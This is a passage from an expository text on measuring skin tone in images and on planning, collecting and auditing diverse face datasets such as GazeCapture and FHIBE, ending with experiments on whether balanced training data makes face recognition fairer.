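In the example above, a grey wall behind the under-exposed person would come out at 7.7% instead of 18%. The software would multiply everything by 2.3, and the angle would return to 40°.

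This corrects only what affected both the wall and the face. Pangelinan and colleagues describe software ratings of skin tone, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), for 150 mugshots of one African American man. Before correction, most ratings were between I and III, because overexposure had left bright highlights on his forehead, nose and cheeks. After correction, most were between III and V, which is probably more accurate but still covers half the scale for the same man.

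Under the best conditions, photographs can nearly replace the colorimeter. When Howard and colleagues used one camera and a grey background to correct the images, the computed lightness had a correlation of 0.92 with the colorimeter readings, compared with 0.45 for the mixed pictures. Photographs from the web have no such background, and even researchers who take their own pictures often leave it out. Bovo, Loukas and Davis (2026), in *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance*, photographed the hands of 436 people with a headset and calculated the ITA from the most brightly lit patch of skin. They call the result a "best-effort proxy", which seems fair because it can show that a dataset includes a range of tones but can't reliably identify each person's tone.

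Poor measurements can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated face matching scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender but not on race, then looked for the statistical model that best explained them. With colorimeter readings, 97% of the best models included lightness and 17% included race. With lightness computed from the mixed photographs, 29% included lightness and nearly all included race, because race predicted a person's real skin tone better than the photographs did. A company that believed such a result might recruit more Black volunteers when it actually needed a better camera.

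### Human raters

People can allow for the lighting in a photograph, but ITA software cannot. In Krishnapriya and colleagues' second mugshot experiment, which used 1,871 colour-corrected pictures of Black men, the six raters' average was 5.2 on the six-level scale and the software's was 4.2. For a few pictures, the raters gave a rating of VI and the software assigned II. The software had averaged all the facial skin, including the shiny parts, while the raters could also look at the shadowed jaw and neck.

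However, all six raters chose the same level for only 2.5% of the pictures, and for about half, their ratings fell within two neighbouring levels. Krishnapriya and colleagues also suspected that the raters had noticed that all the men were Black and adjusted their ratings accordingly.

A second experiment by Cook and colleagues supports that suspicion. They showed 1,523 raters photographs, taken with three cameras, of eight people whose skin they had measured. One camera's pictures were about 22 units darker than another's, but the ratings shifted only as much as a real difference of 2 to 4 units would have shifted them, so the raters had corrected for most of the camera's effect. However, they rated people who identified as Black about two steps darker than white people with the same measured lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all did this.

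With only eight faces, the sample is small, and the size of the effect could be different with others. But the volunteers who rated their own skin showed a smaller bias of the same kind, with white people choosing lighter shades than others whose skin was equally light. This is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to separate the effect of skin tone from that of race, because the ratings depend partly on race. ITA doesn't have this bias, but dim lighting makes skin measure as darker.

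Using more raters helps with some of these problems. Schumann and colleagues collected skin-tone ratings of 19 people from paid annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. The median rating was within one shade of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19. Ratings also varied by location. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India placed one person between shades 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten raters per picture, two from each of five regions, rather than the usual three. Averaging cancels out individual quirks and some regional differences, but it cannot remove a bias that all the raters share.

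Small details of the task also affect the labels. Volunteers in Cook and colleagues' study chose Monk shades 0.7 steps lighter when the scale appeared on a white background instead of a grey one. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used skin tone labels and found that labelling procedures varied widely. "Dark skin" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

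### Models that label skin tone

A trained model could in principle learn to allow for lighting as people do and label millions of pictures cheaply. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), Matias, Lobo and colleagues gathered 42,313 images of 3,564 people from existing face datasets and gave each person one Monk shade. One annotator labelled everybody, and two others independently labelled 1,000 people as a check. On average, two annotators chose the same shade 39% of the time and were within one shade 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, was nonetheless 0.94. It compares the annotators' disagreements with the spread of tones in the sample, so it can be high even when annotators often choose different shades.

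The researchers trained their model, SkinToneNet, once with a random split of the pictures and once with a subject-disjoint split. They then tested both versions on another ten people per shade, none of whom were in the training data. The table gives accuracy with each shade counted equally.

| Split | Regular test, exact shade | Regular test, within one shade | Extra people, exact shade | Extra people, within one shade |
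|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 91% | 94% | 36% | 54% |
| People kept separate | 45% | 90% | 40% | 85% |

With the random split, the same people could appear in both the training and test photos, so the model could do well by recognising them and repeating their labels. This did not help with people who were not in the training data, for whom it scored 45%. That score is better than it looks, because random guessing would get 10% and the human annotators rarely agreed on the exact shade either.

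SkinToneNet was within one shade 90% of the time when given the whole picture, compared with 76% when given the skin alone. The surroundings probably help it estimate the lighting, but they may also let it use cues unrelated to skin. Most of the people with the darkest shades came from two source datasets, CASIA Face Africa and FairFace, so the model could have learned to associate African facial features, or a particular camera, with dark labels. Matias and colleagues show that the model relies mainly on the face and nearby skin, so it is unlikely to be using the background as a shortcut, but it could still be using facial features.

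They also used SkinToneNet to audit well-known face datasets, including CelebA, VGGFace2 and IMDB Faces. All contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, and none had a substantial share of shades 6 to 10. Even FairFace and FACET, which their creators designed with fairness in mind, had plenty of faces only in shades 3 to 5. Shade 1 was also rare.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because on FACET the model matched the human label only 27% of the time and came within one shade 70% of the time. The overall skew is more believable, because Schumann and colleagues found the same pattern with human raters, who labelled 86,809 faces in Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs.

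General-purpose AI models that accept both images and text have also done poorly at classifying skin tone. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) tested five of them on 7,299 images in six categories, from pale to dark. They were right 40% to 49% of the time and tended to label people of intermediate tone as lighter than they were, though they also labelled many brown-skinned people as dark. An ITA method was right 25% of the time, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. The five models were fairly small open ones from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Lu asked them for a one-word description and then converted it to a category, which may explain some of the errors, since many people would call brown skin "dark".

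A model that Lu trained on TrueSkin reached 74% accuracy, but this figure probably overstates how well it works. Lu kept only pictures on which at least four of six annotators agreed, which removed the hardest cases. About three quarters of the images came from an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. When prompted for pale skin, it produced it in 25% of all attempts but in 83% of those set in snow or at night. A model trained on these pictures might learn to associate snow with pale skin. Lu's model was right 31% of the time on Fitzpatrick17k, a separate collection of medical photographs, although that dataset defines its six categories differently.

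### What the label leaves out

Skin tone, even measured perfectly, describes only a small part of how people differ. Someone from southern India and someone from West Africa may have the same Monk shade but different ancestry, face shape and hair. A dataset could therefore include all ten shades and still lack most of the world's variety in faces. This is a good reason to record ancestry alongside skin tone, as Xiang and colleagues did.

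The common scales also capture little about hue (how red or yellow the skin is). ITA is calculated without $a^*$, the red-green part of the colour. If two people both have $L^* = 60$ and $b^* = 15$, but their $a^*$ values are 8 and 16, the second person's skin is visibly redder, yet both have an ITA of 34°. Hue also has little effect on human ratings. In Cook and colleagues' self-rating study, the largest difference in hue between any two volunteers corresponded to little more than one step on the Monk scale. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) therefore proposes measuring skin colour along more than one dimension.

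Skin tone labels still have advantages over race labels. Race labels are often missing from image datasets, partly because privacy law protects information about race, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. A performance gap between skin tones, unlike one between races, can also point to a fix, such as better lighting.

Rough labels can also reveal a large gap in error rates. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% for dark-skinned people and 1% for light-skinned people, the groups are equally large, and 10% of each group has the wrong label. The measured rates would be 18.1% and 2.9%. Because random labelling mistakes shrink the gap, a large gap found with poor labels is probably real, but finding no gap is weaker evidence that none exists.

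This reasoning fails when the same thing causes both the wrong label and the model's error. An under-exposed photograph can make a light-skinned person look dark and also make the face harder to recognise. If the label comes from that photograph, the auditor will count a lighting problem as a skin tone problem. Labelling each person from a separate, well-lit picture avoids this.

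## How a varied dataset is planned and collected

Planning a dataset's variety before anyone takes a picture is much cheaper than adding missing people or lighting to a finished dataset, which means recruiting, photographing and labelling again.

### Choosing and crossing the factors

A plan starts with the intended users and the places where they will use the system. Suppose a company wants to build an eye tracker for adults on video calls at home. Its customers will have every skin tone, some will wear glasses, and they will sit by windows or under weak bulbs in front of whatever webcam they own. The company can leave car interiors and small children out of the dataset, provided it doesn't later sell the tracker to carmakers or schools.

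The developers then choose factors, the conditions they will deliberately vary. A useful factor differs among the intended users and could plausibly change the error. For the eye tracker, skin tone, lighting, camera, glasses and eyelid shape are obvious choices. Other factors, such as hairstyle, are easy to overlook. Xiang and colleagues traced lower face matching accuracy for people with she/her pronouns to their more varied hairstyles.

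Six skin tones, four kinds of lighting and five cameras make 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations. Adding five age groups, each with and without glasses, would raise the number to 1,200.

Developers cross two factors when they make every level of one occur with every level of the other. Counting each level separately doesn't show whether they have done this. A company could photograph 500 darker-skinned people with one webcam in one office and 500 lighter-skinned people with another webcam elsewhere, and report a dataset balanced by skin tone. Nobody could tell from the results whether a performance gap came from the skin, the office or the webcam.

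Some factors are easier to cross than others. A volunteer has only one skin tone but can sit under all four lamps and in front of all five cameras. Photographing ten volunteers per skin tone in all 20 pairings of lamp and camera covers each of the 120 combinations ten times, with 60 people and 1,200 pictures. If each volunteer instead sends one picture from home, the same coverage takes at least 1,200 people. In practice it would take many more, because some lamps and webcams are more common in volunteers' homes than others.

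If 20 situations per person are too many, developers can cover every pairing of skin tone with camera, skin tone with lighting, and camera with lighting, instead of every combination of all three. One way is to number the skin tones, cameras and lightings, then, for each of the 30 pairs of skin tone and camera, add their two numbers, divide by four and use the remainder to choose the lighting. This needs only a quarter of the original combinations and still pairs every lighting with every skin tone and every camera. However, if nobody photographed dark skin in dim light with one particular noisy webcam, developers could miss a fault that appears only in that combination. Such faults are quite plausible, because noise in dim light affects darker faces most.

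### More people or more pictures of each

The 60-person design covers every combination but contains only ten faces per skin tone. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much repeated measurements of the same people are worth. If there are $N$ people with $m$ images each, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between two images of the same person, which equals the share of total variation that lies between people. Every image counts in full when $\rho$ is 0, and extra images of the same person add nothing when it is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) describes the latter extreme for patients who share a clinic. The table shows the effective sample size for two datasets of 10,000 images.

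| Dataset | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 100 images each | 917 | 198 | 111 |
| 1,000 people, 10 images each | 5,263 | 1,818 | 1,099 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the dataset with more people has an effective sample about nine times as large. Taking more pictures of the smaller group would hardly help, because the effective sample cannot exceed $N/\rho$, which is 200 for 100 people. By the same formula, the 213,000 images of 15 people in MPIIGaze have an effective sample of about 30.

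The formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, such as a model's mean error. It assumes that everyone contributes the same number of images, that any two images of one person are equally correlated, and that images of different people are uncorrelated. Real datasets break all of these assumptions to some extent. For example, two frames taken a second apart are more alike than two taken in different months, and volunteers from one campus resemble each other. Training a neural network also differs from estimating an average, so for training data the formula is only a rough guide to how quickly extra images of the same person become less useful.

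The correlation also depends on the variable. Littenberg and MacLean surveyed patients at 73 clinics and found values from 0 to 0.288 for different variables. For skin tone in an image dataset, $\rho$ is close to 1, because each person has only one skin tone. For lighting, it can be close to 0 if each person is photographed in many different rooms. A hundred pictures of each of 100 people could therefore contain thousands of lighting conditions but only 100 skin tones.

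Since recruiting someone costs more than taking another picture of a person who is already there, one picture each is usually not the best choice either. If recruiting a person costs $c_p$ and a picture costs $c_i$, the largest effective sample for a fixed budget comes from

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_i} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With illustrative prices of $20 per person and 20 cents per picture, and a correlation of 0.5 between pictures of the same person, the best number of pictures per person is ten. A budget of $22,000 then pays for 1,000 people and gives an effective sample of 1,818. The same budget gives an effective sample of only about 1,089 with either one picture or 100 pictures per person.

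### GazeCapture

A decade ago, the largest gaze datasets had about 50 people, mostly because researchers invited volunteers to a laboratory one by one. *TurkerGaze* (2015) reported that people with webcams at home could supply eye-tracking data comparable to laboratory data, at least for finding which parts of a picture attract attention. In *Eye Tracking for Everyone* (2016), Krafka, Khosla and colleagues used an iPhone and iPad app to build GazeCapture, which has 2,445,504 frames of 1,474 people.

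Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and received $1 to $1.50 for about ten minutes. Others came from university classes or found the app in the App Store. The app showed a dot for about two seconds, with a pulsating red circle around it to hold the person's attention, and started recording half a second after the dot moved. Participants were unsupervised, so the app checked that they were looking at the dot by flashing the letter L or R for a twentieth of a second near the end. They had to tap the matching side of the screen, and anyone who tapped the wrong side had to repeat the dot.

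The researchers also built variety into the task. An instruction video told people to keep moving their heads and the phone, and the app made them rotate the device after every 60 dots, so that the camera was sometimes below the screen.

To compare the effect of adding people with that of adding frames per person, Krafka and colleagues trained their gaze model on two series of subsets. They increased the number of people in one series and the number of frames per person in the other, keeping the other number fixed each time. The two series had the same total number of frames at each step, and the error fell much faster when the extra frames came from new people.

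This is good evidence for recruiting more people, but it doesn't show that the new faces themselves caused the improvement. Each new participant also brought a new room and usually another phone, while extra frames of the same person came from the same short session. The difference might have been smaller if everyone had recorded themselves in several rooms over several weeks. Adding people also has diminishing returns. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026), a study of reconstructing pictures from brain scans, found that the gains leveled off as the number of training subjects approached 150 to 209.

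Recruiting through an app limited the researchers' control over the mix of participants and devices. Only people with Apple devices could take part, and about 85% of the frames came from phones. When the researchers trained the finished model further for each device and orientation, the average error fell from 1.77 cm to 1.71 cm on phones and from 2.83 cm to 2.53 cm on tablets. The shortage of tablet pictures probably explains part of the larger improvement on tablets, though their bigger screens also allow larger errors.

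Krafka and colleagues trained and tested only on the 61% of frames in which software found both the face and the eyes. If the software failed more often on people with glasses, or on dark faces in dim rooms, the usable data were less varied than the collected data. A count of participants would not reveal this loss of variety, because all but three participants had at least one usable frame.

### Controlled capture

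In a supervised session, researchers can photograph the same person under every lighting condition, which an app cannot do. Bovo and colleagues did this to test whether a virtual-reality headset could tell adults from children by the backs of their hands. Their 436 participants were aged 10 to 67. Each held up both hands under eight lighting conditions, which combined two brightness levels with four positions relative to a portable lamp. A full set was 16 pictures per person, and the researchers obtained 97% of the total.

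The researchers could measure skin tone for 428 people and classed 40% of them as dark, 36% as medium and 24% as light. Because everyone went through the same eight conditions, skin tone was not correlated with the lamp's brightness or position. A display in the headset turned white when the hand was in the right place, about 30 cm from the camera, but participants held their hands freely, as they would in a game. Before storing each picture, software used the headset's depth sensor to remove the background so that a model could not rely on it.

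The researchers set quotas for age and sex in advance and used several recruitment channels to fill them. A recruitment company found children and their guardians, and the team visited London secondary schools. Adults came largely from the staff and students of the University of Greenwich. This may have linked age to background light in a way the lamps could not remove. If the rooms at the schools had different background light from those at the university, children's hands would look slightly different from adults' for a reason unrelated to age. Photographing some adults at the schools would have been a simple safeguard.

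Everyone also used the same headset, a Meta Quest 3, so the dataset covers only one camera model. Other researchers cannot combine these images with their own from other cameras, because the team is keeping them private to protect the children.

### Recording at home

People who record themselves use rooms and cameras that a laboratory would not think to include, but often in awkward combinations. Pictures taken at home can also lack variety in ways that depend on the task. Ranjan and colleagues point out that MPIIGaze contains only a small range of head angles because its participants were looking at their laptop screens.

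In 2021, researchers at Meta published Casual Conversations, a set of about 45,000 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities. They designed it around age, gender, apparent skin type and lighting (*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, 2021). *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, which extended collection beyond the United States. Meta paid 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States for 26,467 videos.

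Participants stated their own age, gender, language and any disability, and could leave out any of these. Trained annotators then labelled skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales and noted how confident they were. They also recorded each video's quality, its setting (indoors or outdoors) and the weather. These labels let a developer check whether a model does badly on a group of people or only on blurry videos.

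Most of the videos show fairly young people indoors. Age and gender also vary with country. The median age was 25 in India and 34 in the United States, and India had far more men relative to women than the other countries. If a model did badly on the Indian videos, the cause might be the rooms or phones there, or the model might be bad at young men's faces. An analyst can rule out age and gender by comparing only similar people across countries, but has to discard much of the data. Quotas within each country would have avoided the problem with less wasted data. For example, recruiters could have stopped accepting men in their twenties in India once they had enough.

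Home recording and controlled capture complement each other. A developer could photograph a few hundred people under every lamp and with every camera, then collect home recordings from thousands of people to cover conditions that nobody planned. A performance gap that appears in both sets of data is less likely to come from a confounder, since the two methods have different weaknesses.

Some dataset licences limit how developers may use the data. The licence for Casual Conversations v2 permits training on the videos but not on certain labels, including age, gender and disability. A company therefore could not use the age labels to build an age estimator.

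### How Sony built FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI extended the use of home photography with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries or areas, taken with 785 camera models. FHIBE is for evaluation, and developers may not train models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*).

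Sony recruited participants through companies that supply data from paid online workers. It assessed ten of these companies, gave six a small trial project and selected four, three of which delivered the images. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, because the consent forms and instructions were in English. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. The pool consists of people who read English and do paid tasks online, so it is narrower than the number of countries suggests.

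The plan was to have roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the companies could not deliver that mix. Hutiri and Hoag report that the dataset overrepresents younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and underrepresents older people and people with lighter skin. The table shows the percentage of each dataset that comes from each region, as calculated by Xiang and colleagues.

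| Region | Casual Conversations v2 (videos) | FHIBE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| Asia and Oceania | 49.8 | 40.6 |
| Europe | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| North America | 7.7 | 6.0 |

Casual Conversations v2 has no videos from Africa, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a model would work there. FHIBE includes images from Africa, but only 0.3% of its images come from low-income countries.

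Each person could submit up to ten pictures, preferably taken at least a week apart. If two pictures were taken less than a week apart, the person had to wear different clothes and be in a different place at a different time of day. These rules lower $\rho$ in the effective-sample formula, because two pictures of the same person no longer share a room or an outfit. Participants could also submit old photographs, so the images date from 2011 to 2024.

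Other rules reduced variety for the sake of quality. Cameras had to have at least eight megapixels and be no older than 2011 models. Sony rejected pictures taken with fisheye lenses, filters or digital zoom, and most blurred pictures. These rules let annotators mark facial features reliably, but testing on FHIBE cannot show how a model would handle a cheap doorbell camera with a very wide lens.

The 785 camera models are of limited use for finding out whether a camera causes errors, because only 1,711 people submitted pictures of themselves, or about two per model. If a face matcher fails on pictures from a certain phone, the cause may be the faces of the few people who used it. Photographing the same 60 people with each of five laboratory webcams would answer the question much better, though only for those webcams.

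Pictures from home also tend to look alike. People who take a picture for a paid task usually stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues compared datasets by their Vendi score, which can be read as the number of completely different images that would contain the same variety. FHIBE scored 70 and Casual Conversations v2 scored 42, while three datasets of web photographs scored between 86 and 151. The score measures how different the images look, not who is in them, so a high score does not imply a good mix of people.

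### Recording where each picture came from

Metadata are the facts stored alongside each image. For FHIBE, each fact came from the image file, the participant or an annotator, whichever was likely to be most accurate. Digital cameras automatically write their model, shutter speed, aperture, light sensitivity (ISO) and focal length into the file. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, as well as the lighting and the weather. Annotators marked things anyone can see in the picture, such as the outline of the body and the direction of the head.

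The camera settings help with the problem that skin pixels alone cannot distinguish a dark face from a badly lit one. If the automatic exposure worked properly, the average brightness of the scene is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{A^2}{t \times \text{ISO}}$$

where $A$ is the aperture number and $t$ the shutter time in seconds. Suppose a phone with a fixed aperture took one picture at 1/1,000 of a second and ISO 50, and another at 1/30 of a second and ISO 1,600. The first scene was about a thousand times as bright. An auditor could use this to compare dark-skinned and light-skinned people in similarly lit scenes, without having to trust anyone's description of a room as "dim".

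The focal length recorded in the file, together with the sensor width, gives the focal length in pixels, which hand and gaze trackers need to work out distances. Developers lose all the metadata if volunteers send pictures through a messaging app that strips it, so they should collect the original files.

Labels assigned by people contain more errors than recorded camera settings. When different annotation companies labelled the same 70 images for Xiang and colleagues, they agreed on over 90% of the outlines and facial landmarks but only about 70% of descriptive attributes. A pilot like this costs little and shows which labels are too unreliable for comparing groups.

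### Checking the pictures and the people

Sony received 28,703 images and released 36% of them. It removed 6,868 for poor quality or breaking the rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. Anyone planning a similar dataset can therefore expect to collect about three times as many images as they need.

It was harder to check whether the people in the pictures had sent them. Someone could download a stranger's photographs and submit them for money, and the dataset would then contain people who had never agreed to take part, with made-up ages and ancestries. An automatic search for copies on the web led to the removal of 321 images of 70 people, but 62% of its matches were false alarms, often different pictures of the same landmark. Staff also looked for inconsistencies, such as a landmark in a different country from the one the participant had given. Altogether, automatic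 and manual checks removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people.

A specialist then searched by hand for a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them (3.5%) online. At the same rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people not checked would also have pictures online. Some people may have posted the pictures themselves, so these figures are not an estimate of fraud, but they do show that even an expensive check leaves some doubt about who is in a dataset.

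These checks also changed the mix of people, because the removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Xiang and colleagues suggest that higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, may have encouraged fraud. Developers should recount the people in each group after every round of checks and recruit replacements where needed.

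In-person capture largely avoids this problem, because a researcher can see who is in front of the camera. A live video in which participants follow a random instruction, such as turning their head to the left, might be a cheaper substitute at home. But it would rule out old photographs, which provide some of the variety in FHIBE.

### Setting aside people and cameras

Developers need a subject-disjoint split to measure performance on unseen users, and must hold out whole cameras to measure it on unseen cameras. It is best to choose both before training begins, so that nobody can pick an easy test set afterwards. In the 60-person design, a developer could hold out two people per skin tone and one of the five cameras. The 1,200 pictures would then divide as follows.

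| | Four training cameras | Held-back camera |
|---|---|---|
| 48 training people | 768 pictures for training | 192 pictures to test a new camera |
| 12 held-back people | 192 pictures to test new people | 48 pictures to test both at once |

Crossing lets the company test new people and a new camera separately. If the error rises only on the held-back camera, the company should buy more cameras before it recruits more people. But crossing leaves only 64% of the pictures for training, and 12 people are too few for a reliable comparison between skin tones. A real project would need far more of both.

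Krafka and colleagues kept 150 people for testing and another 50 for tuning the model, all chosen from participants who had looked at the full set of points. This made the test data even, but people who gave up early, perhaps because they found the task difficult, could appear only in the training data. Bovo and colleagues set aside 15% of their participants and matched them to the rest by age and skin tone, so that no group could be left out of the test set by chance.

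Splitting a dataset by person works only if each person has exactly one identity number. In FHIBE, people who submitted pictures of themselves and people who appeared beside them received separate numbers, so a few people have two. Hutiri and Hoag recommend leaving two-person pictures out of face matching tests, because the test could otherwise count a correct match as a false one. When a dataset is split for training, a person with two numbers could end up on both sides of the split.

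### What the pictures cost

The images for FHIBE cost about $308,500, or $10.75 per image collected. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000 in fixed costs. Neither figure includes the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years. The cost per released image was about $30 without the fixed costs and $74 with them. By comparison, Xiang and colleagues cite $1.08 per image for GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 pictures without human subjects.

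Xiang and colleagues consider this way of collecting data expensive for the amounts modern training requires, and call for research into methods that work at that scale. Qu and colleagues gathered 1.4 million face images from existing datasets for their gaze model. Collecting that many this way, at $30 each, would cost about $42 million before fixed costs and salaries. The price per image might fall for large orders, but it could also rise as recruiters run out of people in the hardest-to-find groups.

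For a developer who mainly needs more people, cost per person is a more useful measure than cost per image. FHIBE's images cost about $156 for each person in the released dataset, whereas GazeCapture's Mechanical Turk workers received at most $1.50 each. The $156 includes the suppliers' fees and the cost of the many pictures that Sony rejected. The money also paid for detailed information about each participant, including their ancestry, which GazeCapture does not record.

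## Whether broader or balanced training data makes models fairer

Developers who widen a dataset usually expect that adding images of a group will lower the model's error rate for that group, and that balanced data, with equal numbers of images from every group, will give every group the same error rate. The evidence for the first expectation is fairly good, but the second has failed in most experiments. Simple arithmetic shows how a group's error rate can fall without matching the other groups' rates.

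### An error curve for two groups

Suppose that a model trained on $n$ images from group $g$ has this error rate for the group:

$$E_g(n) = a_g + \frac{b_g}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The floor $a_g$ is the error that remains however many images of the same kind developers add, perhaps because the group's pictures are underexposed or often mislabelled. The constant $b_g$ sets how much extra error a shortage of images causes. The curve simplifies the formula by Rolf and colleagues and leaves out any benefit a group gets from images of other groups.

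Suppose groups A and B both have $b = 1$, with floors of 1% for A and 3% for B. Increasing group B's images from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers its error rate from about 6.2% (3% + 1/√1,000) to 4%. Group A's error rate with 10,000 images is 2%, so B's is still twice as high even though the data are balanced. Getting group B down to 2% would require better pictures or better labels, because its floor stays at 3% however many images are added.

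The developers could still close the gap by discarding 8,889 of group A's images. With the remaining 1,111, A's error rate rises to 4%, the same as B's, but group B gains nothing. Someone looking only at the performance gap would call this a complete success. It therefore matters whether a gap closed because the worse-served group gained or because the other group lost.

If instead the floors are equal but $b$ is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, the two groups have the same error rate only when the training data has four times as many images of B as of A.

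### Systems that improved after developers added data

The best evidence that adding a missing group helps probably comes from skin-disease classifiers. Daneshjou and colleagues closed the performance gap between light and dark skin by training classifiers further on their varied photographs from Stanford's clinics. Those photographs also differed from the original training data in camera and mix of diseases, and the test photographs came from the same clinics. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from adapting the classifiers to Stanford's photographs in general. That alone would not obviously explain why performance on dark skin caught up with performance on light skin, but a test at another hospital would be more convincing.

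The commercial gender classifiers in *Gender Shades* also improved. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points at all three companies. General progress in the field probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Amazon, which had not faced the first audit, still had much less accurate software.

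It is unclear whether new data produced the gains, because Microsoft had changed its classifier as well as expanding its training data. Separating the two effects would require training both the old and the new classifier on each dataset and comparing the four results. The re-test shows that companies could fix most of the problem quickly once somebody had published it, but other developers can't use it to work out how many images they need.

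### Seven mixes of men and women

Face matchers usually make more errors on women than on men, and the large public training datasets contain fewer women. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested whether one causes the other in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They started from two collections of web photographs, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, and made seven training sets from each:

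- the full collection, with more men than women
- a balanced version, from which they had removed men at random
- five smaller sets, all with the same number of people and images, in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

They then trained one network design on each set with three loss functions, which gave 42 models. Accuracy here is the share of same-person pairs that a model accepts at an FMR of 0.001%, or 100% minus the FNMR. These figures therefore do not measure any gap in false matches, the kind of error that NIST links to training data.

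Training on balanced data did not make accuracy equal for men and women. With the larger balanced sets, accuracy was higher for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the other two, the model failed so badly that it accepted 0.01% of pairs for both sexes. The table gives percent accuracy for the most accurate combination of dataset and loss function, trained on the five smaller sets.

| Women in the training data | White men, mugshots | White women, mugshots | Men, web pictures | Women, web pictures |
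|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9 | 97.7 | 35.4 | 19.4 |
| 75% | 98.6 | 97.6 | 38.2 | 24.2 |
| 50% | 99.2 | 97.5 | 51.7 | 27.2 |
| 25% | 99.2 | 96.5 | 43.4 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 99.5 | 94.9 | 38.8 | 20.4 |

The accuracy gap between men and women was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data, on this test set and the two others. (The paper's abstract has this the other way round, apparently by mistake.) But hardly any of the narrowing came from better accuracy for women. On the mugshots, going from 50% to 75% women raised women's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and lowered men's by 0.7. On the web pictures, the gap shrank from 25 points to 14 but accuracy fell for both sexes, so choosing the mix with the smallest gap would have made the model worse for women.

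The web results are erratic. Models did worse on men when trained only on men than when trained on an equal mix of men and women. Albiero and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this may be due to chance.

Their comparison of the full and balanced collections shows that balancing by deletion can lower accuracy for both sexes. Both versions of MS1MV2 contain the same 1.89 million pictures of women, but the balanced one has about half as many pictures of men as the full one. With the most accurate loss function, deleting those men lowered accuracy on web pictures from 52.4% to 40.0% for men and from 25.7% to 22.3% for women, so women had been benefiting from the pictures of men. With the simplest loss function, deletion raised accuracy for both sexes on every test set, but that method was less accurate overall, so few developers would choose it.

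Training on a single gender also helped women less than men. Men-only training sets gave the best accuracy for men in 20 of 24 cases, while women-only sets gave the best accuracy for women in only 6. In the most extreme case, replacing a quarter of an all-female training set with men raised accuracy for African American women by 14 points.

Something other than their numbers in the training data must keep women's error rates up, which would correspond to a higher floor in the error curve. Members of the same research group had earlier tested the obvious explanations by selecting test images with similar make-up, forehead hair, head pose and expression. The matcher was still better at telling men apart than at telling women apart. Pangelinan and colleagues report a gap in the same direction among white, African American and Asian people, so the cause is probably not specific to one group's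 photographs.

### Unequal mixes of ethnic groups

For ethnic groups too, an unequal mix can give more even results than an equal one. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained ArcFace on 89 different mixes of people labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian in a public dataset. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 images each. The researchers then used 6,000 pairs of pictures from each group to measure how often the model correctly decided whether a pair showed the same person. They defined bias as the variance of the four accuracies (the average squared distance from their mean). The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the mixes.

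| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
| 40% African, 20% from each other group | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 9.4 |

Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the mix with 30% African people, which had the same mean accuracy as the equal mix and much lower variance. However, about two thirds of that drop in variance came from lower accuracy for Caucasian people. Variance is a poor guide here because it falls when the best-served group loses accuracy. The mix with 40% African people looks better, even though its variance is higher. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for African people, rose slightly for Asian and Indian people, and fell by only 0.4 points for Caucasian people.

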